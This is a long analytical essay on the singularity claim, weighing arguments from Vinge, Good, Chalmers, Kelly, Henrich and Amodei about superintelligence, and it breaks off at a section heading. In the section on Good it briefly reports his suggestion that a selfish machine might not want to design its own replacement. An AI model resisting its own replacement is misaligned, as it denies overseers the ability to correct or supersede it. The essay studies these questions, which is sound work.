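# The claim that smarter-than-human machine intelligence will transform the world within a century

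## What the claim says, and what its terms mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which technology produces minds more intelligent than any human's, followed by an upheaval in human life. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers had discussed it for decades before Michael Anissimov and Roko Mijic wrote a ten-part series on it for general readers, which the American magazine GOOD ran between November 2009 and January 2010. *Singularity 101*, the opening part, reported that a growing number of academics and technologists saw the event as a serious prospect for the coming century. In the next part, Anissimov and Mijic wrote that researchers in the 21st century might learn to build an intelligence that surpasses ours as ours surpasses a chimp's, and that this would probably be the most important event in human history. Later parts covered machines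 that build products atom by atom, the danger of a machine with the wrong goals, the wealth that a well-designed one might bring, and the bad habits of futurists.

Anissimov was media director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and helped to organise the annual Singularity Summit. The institute, which later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), promoted "friendly" AI, meaning AI whose motives are reliably benevolent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow there, had worked on the problem for years and had described the design features such a system would need in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). Mijic was a Cambridge mathematics graduate who blogged about the future and the foundations of ethics. The series is therefore at least partly advocacy, and it does not try to survey expert opinion, but it states the claim plainly, as a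 newcomer would have met it.

### What counts as smarter than human

Smarter-than-human intelligence, or superintelligence, means a mind that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science and planning. Excelling at one task is not enough. A philosophy lecture from the University of Notre Dame gives the example of a machine that can beat you at chess but cannot work out how to make coffee or negotiate a starting salary. Human-level AI is a lower bar, meaning a machine that can do roughly all the intellectual work a human can.

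Writers set different thresholds for superintelligence. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Anissimov and Mijic set a stricter standard in *Thinking About the Future*, requiring a mind that solves all well-defined problems much better than a human or a group of humans. A machine could outperform every living physicist individually and still fail that test if it didn't do much better than a large physics department.

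In *Building the Everything Machine*, Anissimov and Mijic used "smarter-than-human intelligence" to mean a single thinker with better basic machinery than a human's for memory, creativity, pattern-matching and decisions. They excluded groups such as companies and countries, even though these already achieve things that no single person could. They compared an organisation to a tribe of chimps, which does not count as a smarter-than-chimp intelligence.

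For the claim to be true, technology must also produce this thinker. A technological medium is anything built or engineered that thought runs on, such as computer hardware, rather than an unaided biological brain. A person with a brain implant or edited genes would count, so the claim could come true without a thinking computer.

### Several routes to the same event

The GOOD articles mention four ways of getting there:

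- Artificial intelligence. Researchers work out the principles on which minds operate and write software that uses them.
- Brain emulation, or "uploading", which means running a detailed simulation of a particular brain on a computer so that it thinks as the brain did. As *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* explains, this requires detailed scanning of a brain and a way of turning the scans into a model, and of course a computer able to run the result.
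- Brain-computer interfaces, which connect neurons to outside hardware. Anissimov cited the call by Ed Boyden of MIT for an "exocortex", an artificial assistant to the natural brain.
- Biological enhancement by drugs, gene therapy or, as Anissimov and Mijic, in *Birthing Gods*, added, genetic engineering.

Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who did most to spread the idea, had drawn up a similar list in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He named thinking computers, intimate human-computer interfaces, biological improvement, and large computer networks that, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. The last of these is hard to reconcile with Anissimov's exclusion of organisations, because it is unclear how such a network and its users would differ from a very effective group of people.

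Vinge called the number of routes a further reason for confidence, since only one of them needs to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four routes has a 20% chance of success within the century and that the chances are independent. The probability that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. But the routes are not independent. Vinge noted that three of his four depend in large part on better computer hardware, so having several routes raises the probability by less than their number suggests. If those three succeeded or failed together, there would in effect be two routes, and the probability would drop to 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

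The list also affects where to look for progress. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably a much easier route than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human.

### Faster minds and better minds

A mind could surpass ours by doing the same thinking in less time, or by thinking thoughts of which we are incapable. Vinge called the fast kind "weak superhumanity". His example is a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. In one day of the jailers' time the prisoner has about 2,700 years in which to devise advice that happens to lead to release. Anissimov used the term "weak superintelligence" in the same way, for emulated human minds that run at high speed. Part of the appeal of this idea is the raw speed of electronics: neurons fire about 200 times a second at best, Anissimov and Mijic pointed out, while transistors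 switch more than two billion times a second. (A neuron does more in one firing than a transistor does in one switch, so the ratio of ten million overstates the likely gain.)

Vinge admitted that "strong superhumanity" is harder to describe. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. If he was right, some minds differ in kind, so that one could not reach another's insights in any amount of time.

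The distinction affects how much anyone can say about the consequences. We can reason fairly well about a fast human-like mind, because we know what human researchers achieve in a decade and can ask what would happen if they did the same work in a week. We have no similar basis for reasoning about a strongly superhuman mind. Vinge observed that most speculation used the weak model, but he believed that thinking about the strong one would lead to better guesses. The philosopher David Chalmers (2016) similarly distinguishes runaway growth in speed from runaway growth in intelligence, and treats the two as logically independent.

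### Three meanings of "Singularity"

In this literature, "the Singularity" usually means the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence through technology, and the upheaval expected to follow. Speakers at the same conference have used the word to mean different things. Yudkowsky sorted these meanings into three schools in an essay published by MIRI (2007), and described a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

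| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, from which one can date new technologies fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Only a mind at least as smart could know what a superhuman one would do, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
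| Intelligence explosion | Minds make technology; once technology makes better minds, the loop closes | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process reaches physical limits | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

As Yudkowsky noted, the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 and describe the world of that year. If smarter-than-human minds arrive before then, the event-horizon school denies that anyone can describe what follows. The intelligence-explosion school expects chips to improve faster than Moore's law predicts, because their designers would think at electronic speed.

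The schools also need different evidence. Long records of computer performance are direct evidence about accelerating change but only indirect evidence about an intelligence explosion, a feedback process in which intelligent machines design more intelligent machines, each step making the next easier or faster. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* places the start of this process at the point when a machine surpasses human skill at designing AI, and a chart of chip speeds can't show when that will happen.

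The name "singularity" comes from the point at which a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it grows towards infinity, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains. The function 1/(T − t) does this as the time t approaches the date T. An exponential curve keeps getting steeper but has a finite value on every date, so a steady doubling of computer power contains no singular point, and anyone who wants a date from it has to choose a threshold. Even the upward trend is open to dispute. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found that simple functions describe the acceleration of change over billions of years surprisingly well, and concluded that their singular point more probably marks the moment when the pace starts to slow.

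Some of the confusion over the word "singularity" is historical. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that his colleague John von Neumann had spoken of ever faster progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge quoted the remark but thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, whereas Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Kurzweil, an inventor and popular author, took up the word in earnest only after 2000, according to the magazine Maisonneuve (2010), and Yudkowsky criticised his use of it from the audience at futurist meetings.

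The GOOD series also mixes the schools. In the first part, Anissimov adopted the event-horizon sense and compared the Singularity to a black hole, beyond whose edge our models fail. In the second, Mijic expected a sequence of self-improving intelligences to cure all human diseases, capture the sun's entire energy output and colonise the galaxy at nearly the speed of light. If our understanding fails at the Singularity, it is hard to see what Mijic's confidence is based on.

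Results can be easier to foresee than methods. A weak chess player cannot name the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, but can safely predict that Deep Blue will win, because everyone knows it was built to win. A superintelligence's goal is in doubt, so any optimistic account of what follows rests on an assumption about that goal. Anissimov's article on the benefits openly assumes from the start that the programmers have made the AI friendly, while Mijic's list of wonders leaves the assumption unstated.

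### Four steps, and what would refute each

The claim combines four assertions, some of which could be true while others are false: smarter-than-human minds are possible, they will arrive within a century, they will transform the world, and people should therefore attend to them now.

One working example would prove that smarter-than-human machine intelligence is possible. Proving it impossible is harder, because repeated failure shows only that nobody has succeeded yet. That would take an argument that engineered systems cannot, in principle, support such intelligence, and Vinge pointed to the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle for the best-known attempts. He also described how the effort would fail in practice. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex machines, and nothing would ever "wake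 up".

The assertion about timing has the clearest test, because it is false if the century ends without a smarter-than-human machine. Until then, evidence can only make it more or less probable.

The part of the claim about transformation is conditional on smarter-than-human machines existing, so it can be tested directly only once they do. It would be false if they then worked among us for decades while the economy, science and daily life went on much as before. Anissimov considered the objection that this could happen because a brilliant mind would still have to wait for slow people and ordinary factories. He replied that it could build its own self-replicating manufacturing units. A common measure of transformation is explosive growth, meaning that the world economy grows by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. This measure is imperfect because human extinction would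 also be a transformation but would not show up as growth.

Whether the matter deserves attention now depends on values as well as facts. There is no case for attention now if nothing done today could change the outcome, or if preparation could wait without harm. The case is weaker if the same effort would do more good elsewhere. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* argues that smarter-than-human AI could merit serious concern even if it is a century or more away, because nobody knows how long it will take to give an AI ethical goals.

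None of the four steps requires an intelligence explosion or smooth exponential progress. Superhuman minds might arrive through slow human research and still transform the world. Luke Muehlhauser, who later headed the Singularity Institute, wrote in "My Own Story", part of *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, that machines would surpass us "sometime this century" and that this did not depend on Kurzweil's vision of accelerating change.

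### How weak "within a century" is

For a text from 2009, the coming century ends in about 2109, while "this century" and "the 21st century" end in 2100. Both deadlines are much later than the specific dates that many of the same writers gave. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and Kurzweil has named 2045.

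Mijic recommended replacing single dates with probability distributions. Two forecasters who do this can disagree sharply about the near future and still both think the century claim is more likely true than false. For example, if one describes the arrival of superintelligence by a normal distribution with a mean of 2045 and a standard deviation of 30 years, the chance of arrival is 31% by 2030 and 98% by 2109. If the other uses the same standard deviation but a mean of 2100, the chances are about 1% and 62%.

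A missed date therefore weakens the claim only to a limited extent. The twentieth century ended without the machine Good expected. If 2030 ends without one too, Vinge's window will have closed, but the claim put to GOOD's readers will still have 79 years left.

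## The argument from what human intelligence has done

The most familiar reason to expect smarter-than-human minds to transform the world is that human minds have already done so. The evidence comes from comparing humans with our closest relatives. The argument concerns what would happen if smarter-than-human minds arrived. It assumes that they can exist and gives no date for their arrival.

### From chimpanzees to humans

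Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same parts. *Think Twice* (2013), an essay in defence of the Singularity, quotes a study which found that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. It is roughly three and a half times as big as a chimpanzee's, but has the usual share of its neurons in each main region.

The difference in power between humans and chimps is far larger. Anissimov and Mijic point out in GOOD that no chimp has won a Nobel Prize in physics. Humans have taken over much of the planet's land, built skyscrapers and economies, and invented nuclear weapons. Humans did this in a few tens of thousands of years, while life on Earth is about four billion years old.

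The next step is to credit this to intelligence. In a 2007 talk, Yudkowsky said that our species did not rise to prominence by lifting heavier weights than other species. He also objected to equating intelligence with book learning, which leads people to say that success takes more than intelligence. He said social skills are in the brain too. In this broad sense, all technology from agriculture to nuclear weapons is a by-product of intelligence. If so, a similar jump starting from human intelligence should bring a comparable change.

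The strength of the analogy depends on how far machines would surpass humans. Mijic imagined a gap as wide as that between chimpanzees and humans. But a machine only slightly better than the best humans would count as superintelligent, and it would be much closer to us than we are to chimpanzees. Anyone who relies on the analogy therefore needs a reason to think that machines would go well past the human level. Self-improvement is one possible reason, and Vinge offered another.

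### Thinking as simulation

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge compared how natural selection and humans find out what works. Natural selection has to try everything in the real world. An animal with a slightly better wing leaves more offspring, and the improvement spreads over many generations. Humans can test ideas in their heads. Someone who wants to cross a river can imagine a thin log breaking and pick a thicker one, which takes a few seconds and puts nobody at risk. Vinge thought this lets us solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He argued that machines that ran such tests much faster still would leave us as far behind as we have left other animals.

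Vinge's version is easier to assess because it names a mechanism, namely simulation. A simulation is useful only as far as it matches the world. Natural selection doesn't have this problem, because its trials happen in the world itself. A machine with a bad model would just reach the wrong answer sooner. So the argument is most convincing for problems whose rules we already know, such as chess or the load on a bridge, and much less convincing for biology, where most of the work is finding the rules.

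### What machines might have that brains lack

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon drew up a list of advantages that software minds would have over us, which *Think Twice* quotes in full. The advantages that matter most here, together with one from the GOOD series, are:

- Speed. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 75 metres per second at most, and nobody can move a brain to faster hardware. People do this with software all the time.
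- Copying. A second human expert takes as long to train as the first, whereas a copy of a program has all the skills of the original. If one AI became 10% better than the rest at earning money per dollar of hardware, its copies could replace the others and the whole population would improve by 10%.
- Memory. Skull size and the body's energy supply limit us to 85–100 billion neurons. A machine could fill a warehouse, and it could pass on its memories exactly.
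- Direct use of data. Anissimov and Mijic, in *The Benefits of a Successful Singularity*, expected AIs to draw on everything freely available on the internet and to think in detailed simulations.

Copying is the least speculative of these, because all existing software can be copied. Its value depends on the work. A hundred copies can do a hundred separate tasks in the time one copy takes to do one, but they can't divide up a task in which each step must follow the one before.

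The evidence for learning from data alone is weaker. Anissimov cited EPFL research in which people improved at a perceptual skill as much by imagining images as by seeing them. He took this to mean that a learner needs a certain amount of information and can then practise internally. That may be true of skills, but imagined practice won't reveal a fact that nobody has observed.

Speed is the easiest advantage to quantify. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so at a million times human speed a year of thought takes about 32 seconds, and a forty-year career takes 21 minutes. *Think Twice* imagines a mind running ten million times faster than ours. In about two hours, it would live through as many years as have passed since the founding of Rome. Some of the essay's other figures are wrong. It says the mind would take 2,400 years to live through the time since the dinosaurs, but the correct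 figure is about 2,400 days. It also suggests that the mind might have decades to think while a single neuron fires. If a neuron fires 200 times a second, the mind would have about 14 hours.

### Why fast switches do not make an equally fast mind

The factor of ten million is the ratio of transistor speed to neuron speed in the GOOD series. The magazine Nautilus arrived at the same factor using a higher peak rate for neurons, about 1,000 firings a second, and a correspondingly faster computer. Both ratios compare single parts, but the speed of thought also depends on how many parts work at once and how many operations each thought takes.

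According to the research project AI Impacts, the brain has about 100 billion neurons working in parallel, each with roughly two or three thousand connections. The project's best guess is that an average neuron fires only 0.1 to 2 times a second, far below the peak of 200. Dettmers (2015) pointed out that neurons also keep learning when they aren't firing, because proteins inside them process information too.

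The inference fails on Anissimov's own hardware figures. Anissimov and Mijic put a $10,000 desktop supercomputer at 933 billion operations per second and cited a common estimate of 10¹⁷ for the brain. On that desktop machine, a program that reproduced a brain perfectly and needed 10¹⁷ operations for each second of thought would take about 107,000 seconds, or 30 hours, to produce one second of thought. The machine's transistors switch ten million times faster than neurons fire, yet the program would run about a hundred thousand times more slowly than a person thinks. Running it at a million times human speed would take 10²³ operations per second, equal to a hundred million of the supercomputers that the article mentions.

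Fast switches still matter, because anyone who can pay for enough of them could build a fast mind. A commenter on the online post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* considered a hardware design for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, that gives every weight (a number learned in training) its own multiplying circuit, running at the speed of an Nvidia H100 chip. The commenter estimated that it would run one to two million times faster than the brain and need about 310,000 times the silicon area of one H100. The speed estimate still compares clock ticks with nerve firings, and the commenter expected that a system as intelligent as a human would need many more weights.

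Actual AI systems are a better guide to speed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that they read and write at 10 to 100 times human speed, and that larger models had slowed them down about as much as better chips had sped them up. This advantage is at least 100,000 times smaller than the ratio between transistor and neuron speeds, but it would still be large, since a year of desk work would take between four days and five weeks.

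### One case, and perhaps the wrong cause

Only one lineage has gone from living like other apes to dominating the planet, and it had advantages besides intelligence. Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology at Harvard, described some of them in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*). Our ancestors had hands that could use tools. They probably lived in large groups as a defence against predators, and the climate was changing at a pace that made it worthwhile to learn from one's parents. With only one case, nobody can work out how much each factor contributed.

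A defender can fairly answer that one case proves such a jump can happen, but it doesn't tell us how much power a given increase in intelligence brings. *Think Twice* assumes by default that adding neurons to a human brain could open a gap like the one between us and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky was more careful in *New report*. He read the growth of our ancestors' brains as evidence that extra brain size added more and more to evolutionary fitness, presumably because the wiring had improved, but he denied that this growth directly shows how intelligence scales with brain size.

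Henrich's main objection is that humans owe their success more to accumulated culture than to clever individuals. European explorers often starved in places where foragers had lived for thousands of years, though nobody supposes the explorers were less intelligent. They lacked knowledge that the foragers had built up over generations. People who use such knowledge often cannot explain it. Bitter cassava contains cyanide, and South Americans developed a long procedure to make it safe. When the plant reached Africa without that procedure, people there ate it badly processed and fell ill. Similarly, Hadza hunters in Tanzania could explain some of the mechanics of their bows to researchers but had never tried making one from a different wood.

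The record of brain size also fits the analogy badly. Neanderthals had larger brains than the people who displaced them, and Henrich told Patel that human brains have been shrinking for the last 10,000 years. Anissimov and Mijic dated the last emergence of "a new level of intelligence" to about 12,000 years ago. If both dates are right, the takeover sped up while individual brains got smaller, so something other than brain size was driving it. Within our species, brain size accounts for only about 6% to 12% of the variation in IQ, based on correlations of 0.24 from Henrich and 0.35 from Muehlhauser and Salamon.

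Culture cannot be the whole explanation, because it needs brains that can absorb it. A chimpanzee that lives among people picks up very little of their culture. And if Henrich is right that culture made humans powerful, machines might be better at that too. He describes a society as a "collective brain" that innovates faster when it has more members and better connections between them. Patel suggested to him that AIs could copy everything they know, share it without the bottleneck of speech, and multiply as fast as the hardware allowed. Compared with them, humans would be like the isolated population of Tasmania, with fewer members and poorer connections.

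Henrich agreed that this had great potential, but he had doubts. Many inventions began as copying errors, and others came from chance meetings. He mentioned a study that found Silicon Valley companies cite each other's patents more often when their staff go to the same coffee shops. A population of perfect copies might lose both sources of novelty. It might also miss the shocks, such as wars and pandemics, that force human groups to change. Patel suggested running many different AI organisations and copying whichever worked best, and Henrich accepted that such variety could help.

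His objection therefore applies much more to a lone brilliant machine than to a large population of machines. It also makes the definition of superintelligence in the GOOD series look too narrow, because Anissimov excluded companies and countries. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue that political, legal and scientific institutions are part of how humans think well in groups, so a forecast that looks only at individual minds leaves out much of what gave humans their power.

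### Can thought replace experiments?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the technology magazine Wired, thought that enthusiasts for the Singularity had confused intelligence with work. In *Thinkism*, Kelly (2008) set out to refute a scenario from the Singularity Institute. In it, an AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours, solves the protein folding problem in a few more hours, and emails orders to laboratories that make proteins. Two days later it has the parts of a tiny machine that can build more advanced ones. Yudkowsky had told much the same story in his talk.

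Kelly supposed that such an AI appeared on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and asked what would happen the next day. His answer was "not much". He argued that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and greater intelligence can't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than ours would still need a collider to learn anything new about particles. He called the belief that thinking alone could produce such discoveries "thinkism". His later essay *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) extended the point to simulations, which run faster than their subjects only because they leave something out. A complete simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body.

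*Think Twice*, a direct reply to the earlier essay, proposes that a superintelligence could run experiments faster, on a smaller scale, in parallel, and with better judgement about which ones to run. One laboratory robot already tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Engineers simulate a bridge using general laws that earlier observation has confirmed, rather than modelling every atom, and a fast mind could build up similar laws for other fields. *Think Twice* also lists inventions that came late although the parts were available, such as the hot-air balloon, which the Romans could have made.

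Running experiments in parallel saves time only when they don't depend on each other's results. Suppose a cure needs 1,000 experiments that take a month each. If they are independent, a thousand robots can finish in a month. If they must be done in 50 rounds of 20, with each round depending on the last, the work takes at least 50 months, however quickly the machine thinks in between. A more intelligent experimenter might need fewer rounds, which is how intelligence would save the most time. *Think Twice* suggests that ten experiments might do the work of a thousand, but gives no example.

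The protein folding scenario has since had a partial test. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize, but it did not lead to self-building machines within days. This suggests that predicting how proteins fold was a smaller part of the difficulty of building such machines than the scenario assumed. However, AlphaFold is a narrow tool, so its history can't settle what a superintelligence would do with the same knowledge.

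Kelly expected AI to speed up science significantly. He and his critics disagree about whether the results would take days or decades, but either timescale is compatible with a transformation within a century.

### Is there a higher level to reach?

In the 2017 essay, Kelly argued that the idea of a superhuman AI rests on five assumptions, and he countered each with a claim of his own.

| Assumption | Kelly's counter-claim |
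|---|---|
| AI is already becoming smarter than us at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning |
| AI will be general-purpose, like human intelligence | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs won't be either |
| Silicon can support human intelligence | Cost will limit the emulation of human thought in other materials |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
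| A superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

Kelly was less firm in 2008, when he wrote that a machine smarter than us was probably possible and might well emerge before 2045.

The analogy with chimpanzees does not need all five assumptions. It does not require exponential progress, unlimited intelligence, or new minds that think as we do. It does require room for one more large step in intelligence, and Kelly asked what evidence we have that humans are not already at the maximum. There is no direct evidence, but it would be a strange coincidence if we were. Our brains stopped growing because of limits on their volume and energy use, which have no obvious connection with the greatest intelligence that physics allows.

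His case against a single scale of intelligence is more persuasive. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and squirrels remember the locations of thousands of acorns, which no human could do. But humans took over the squirrels' habitat without being better at everything, and a machine might not need to be better than us at everything either. The definition of superintelligence also doesn't require a single scale, since we can compare performance task by task.

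Kelly doubted that any one machine would pass such a test, because engineers always face trade-offs and a general-purpose device performs worse than specialised ones. He noted that after 200 years of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. This trade-off holds when resources are fixed, but a computer with more hardware can hold more specialised programs. The large language models that appeared after his essay also write, translate and program with a single network, so they are poor examples of the narrow minds he expected. His industrial comparison also weakens his case, because the industrial revolution transformed the world without an all-purpose machine. Kelly himself rejected the idea of a superhuman mind but still expected AI to "touch and remake everything in our lives" by the end of the century.

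### Amodei on the limits of intelligence

Dario Amodei, who worked as a biologist before he ran an AI company, takes a position between Kelly and the enthusiasts. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can direct laboratory work. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and rejects both the idea that it would transform everything within days and the idea that it would add very little. He kept the same definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay about risks.

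Amodei's reasoning borrows from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and extra intelligence likewise helps little when something else is in short supply. He names five possible limits. The outside world moves at its own speed, as Kelly said of cells. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics. Some systems are chaotic, so small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the error doubled every day, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend a forecast by only ten days. People and their laws slow things down, sometimes for good reason, and nothing can get around the laws of physics.

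Even so, Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many also could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so many more researchers could pursue them in parallel, and he guesses that AI would raise the rate at least tenfold.

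Clinical trials are the obvious obstacle. He argues that they are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so only a large study can detect their benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which worked very well, in nine months.

The tenfold figure is a guess, as Amodei says himself, and the evidence for it is biased by hindsight. We know CRISPR was worth pursuing because somebody eventually pursued it. Biologists in the 1980s had many other curiosities to investigate, most of which led nowhere, and it may have taken years of experiments to find out which were worth pursuing. Amodei also runs a company that sells AI, and he acknowledges that such companies can sound like propagandists when they describe its benefits.

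The limits he describes are looser than they first appear, because he expects intelligence to overcome many of them in time, for example through laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments. He is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one. The average rate is at least as high in the first case, but experiments and new equipment impose a delay at the start, which takes up most of a single year but only a small part of ten.

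## Whether machines can match the brain and then improve themselves

The comparison between chimpanzees and humans leaves open whether engineers can build a mind at least as capable as ours, and whether such a mind would then far surpass us. People who think human-level AI is possible usually argue from the fact that the brain is a physical object. Those who expect machines to go much further usually argue that there will be an intelligence explosion.

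### Why human-level AI should be possible

A brain consists of cells, and the cells consist of molecules that obey the same physical laws as everything else. So whatever the brain does when it thinks, something that engineers build could in principle do as well. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set this thought out as premises that a critic can attack one at a time. He calls it the emulation argument:

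1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI, by which he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human.

Every other organ in the body seems to be a machine in this sense, and Chalmers sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. He counts an emulation as AI because it would reproduce, at least roughly, how a human behaves. Our capacity to emulate the brain is the hardest part to establish. Chalmers argues that we can simulate physical processes as closely as we like. But a practical emulation has to leave out most of the detail, as Kelly's objection to simulations implies, and nobody yet knows how much of that detail matters.

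His other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce something similar much faster. A critic can reply that evolution may have needed enormous luck. Our existence is poor evidence against this, because any creature that asks where its intelligence came from must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion.

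Both arguments are strong evidence that matter can think, but weaker evidence that we will build something that does. Chalmers acknowledged that every approach to AI had proved surprisingly hard and that reasonable-looking predictions had failed, but he still thought the balance of considerations clearly favoured the view that AI will eventually be possible.

### The objections of Penrose and Searle

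The physicist Roger Penrose argues that no computer program could do everything a human mathematician does. He relies on Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Penrose holds that mathematicians can see such statements are true, so their thinking can't consist of following rules. The usual reply is that mathematicians can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about the rules in their own head.

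Chalmers points out that the argument does not rule out artificial minds even if it is sound. Penrose accepts that the brain is a mechanical system, but thinks it uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If so, engineers could try to build devices that use the same processes. This is compatible with the claim about smarter-than-human minds, which allows for any engineered medium. But if Penrose is right, it would matter a great deal for timing, because ordinary computers would never be enough and physicists would first have to work out what the brain is doing.

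John Searle objected that running the right program is not sufficient for understanding. He imagined himself in a room, using a rulebook to answer questions in written Chinese. People outside receive sensible answers, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. On this view, even a perfect emulation of a brain might have no mind.

Even if Searle is right that the Chinese room understands nothing, it still gives sensible answers. A machine could likewise design a working drug whether or not it understood chemistry. For this reason Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, and notes that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world even if they were not conscious. Searle's objection matters much more for whether a person would survive being uploaded, or whether we could wrong a machine by switching it off.

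A more serious obstacle would be a non-physical part of the mind that influences the brain and can't be copied. Chalmers is sympathetic to the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that such a part exists. He doesn't consider the question settled.

### Good's argument of 1965

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good. In Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, most of the text is about how brains represent meaning, and Good bet that the first such machine would probably use "vast artificial neural circuitry". The argument about the explosion takes up only a few sentences:

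- Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities at which an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person.
- Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
- An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow, and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that people would never have to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine, on condition that it was obedient enough to explain how they could control it. Later writers, including Chalmers, often leave out this condition when they quote him.

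Good's reasoning has a gap, because it compares the machine with any single person, while a large team would probably build it. A machine that is a better designer than every member of that team might still be worse than the whole team, and then it couldn't improve on their work by itself. Running many copies of the machine can close this gap. A second gap is harder to close. Even an excellent designer can make only small improvements if the remaining ones are very difficult to find.

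Good (1962) also suggested that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers divides Good's argument into three steps and gives each a deadline.

| Premise | What must happen | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | People create AI, at least as intelligent as an average human | Within centuries |
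| Extension | AI leads to AI+, more intelligent than the most intelligent human | Within decades of AI |
| Amplification | AI+ leads to AI++, as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse | Within decades of AI+ |

AI+ is roughly what the century claim needs. Chalmers keeps the word "superintelligence" for AI++, which is a far higher standard.

His argument for the step from AI to AI+ relies on an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

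Brain emulation provides one of the best arguments that AI is possible, but making an emulation of an average brain more accurate would not make it more intelligent than an average person. Chalmers replies that emulations could help us find an extendible method, meaning one that can be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Emulations could run on faster hardware or in large groups, researchers could modify them, and studying them would teach us how brains work.

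The step to AI++ depends on the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. If the gains instead halve with each generation (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), as in an example Chalmers uses, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

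His evidence for the thesis is thin. He observes that Alan Turing's design ability was only a fairly small step above an average person's, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that one example from the earliest days of computing cannot show that high returns will last, because the easy discoveries were still available then. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Both points seem right, at least in showing that the thesis needs much better evidence than the Turing example.

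### Defeaters, and whether the argument gives a date

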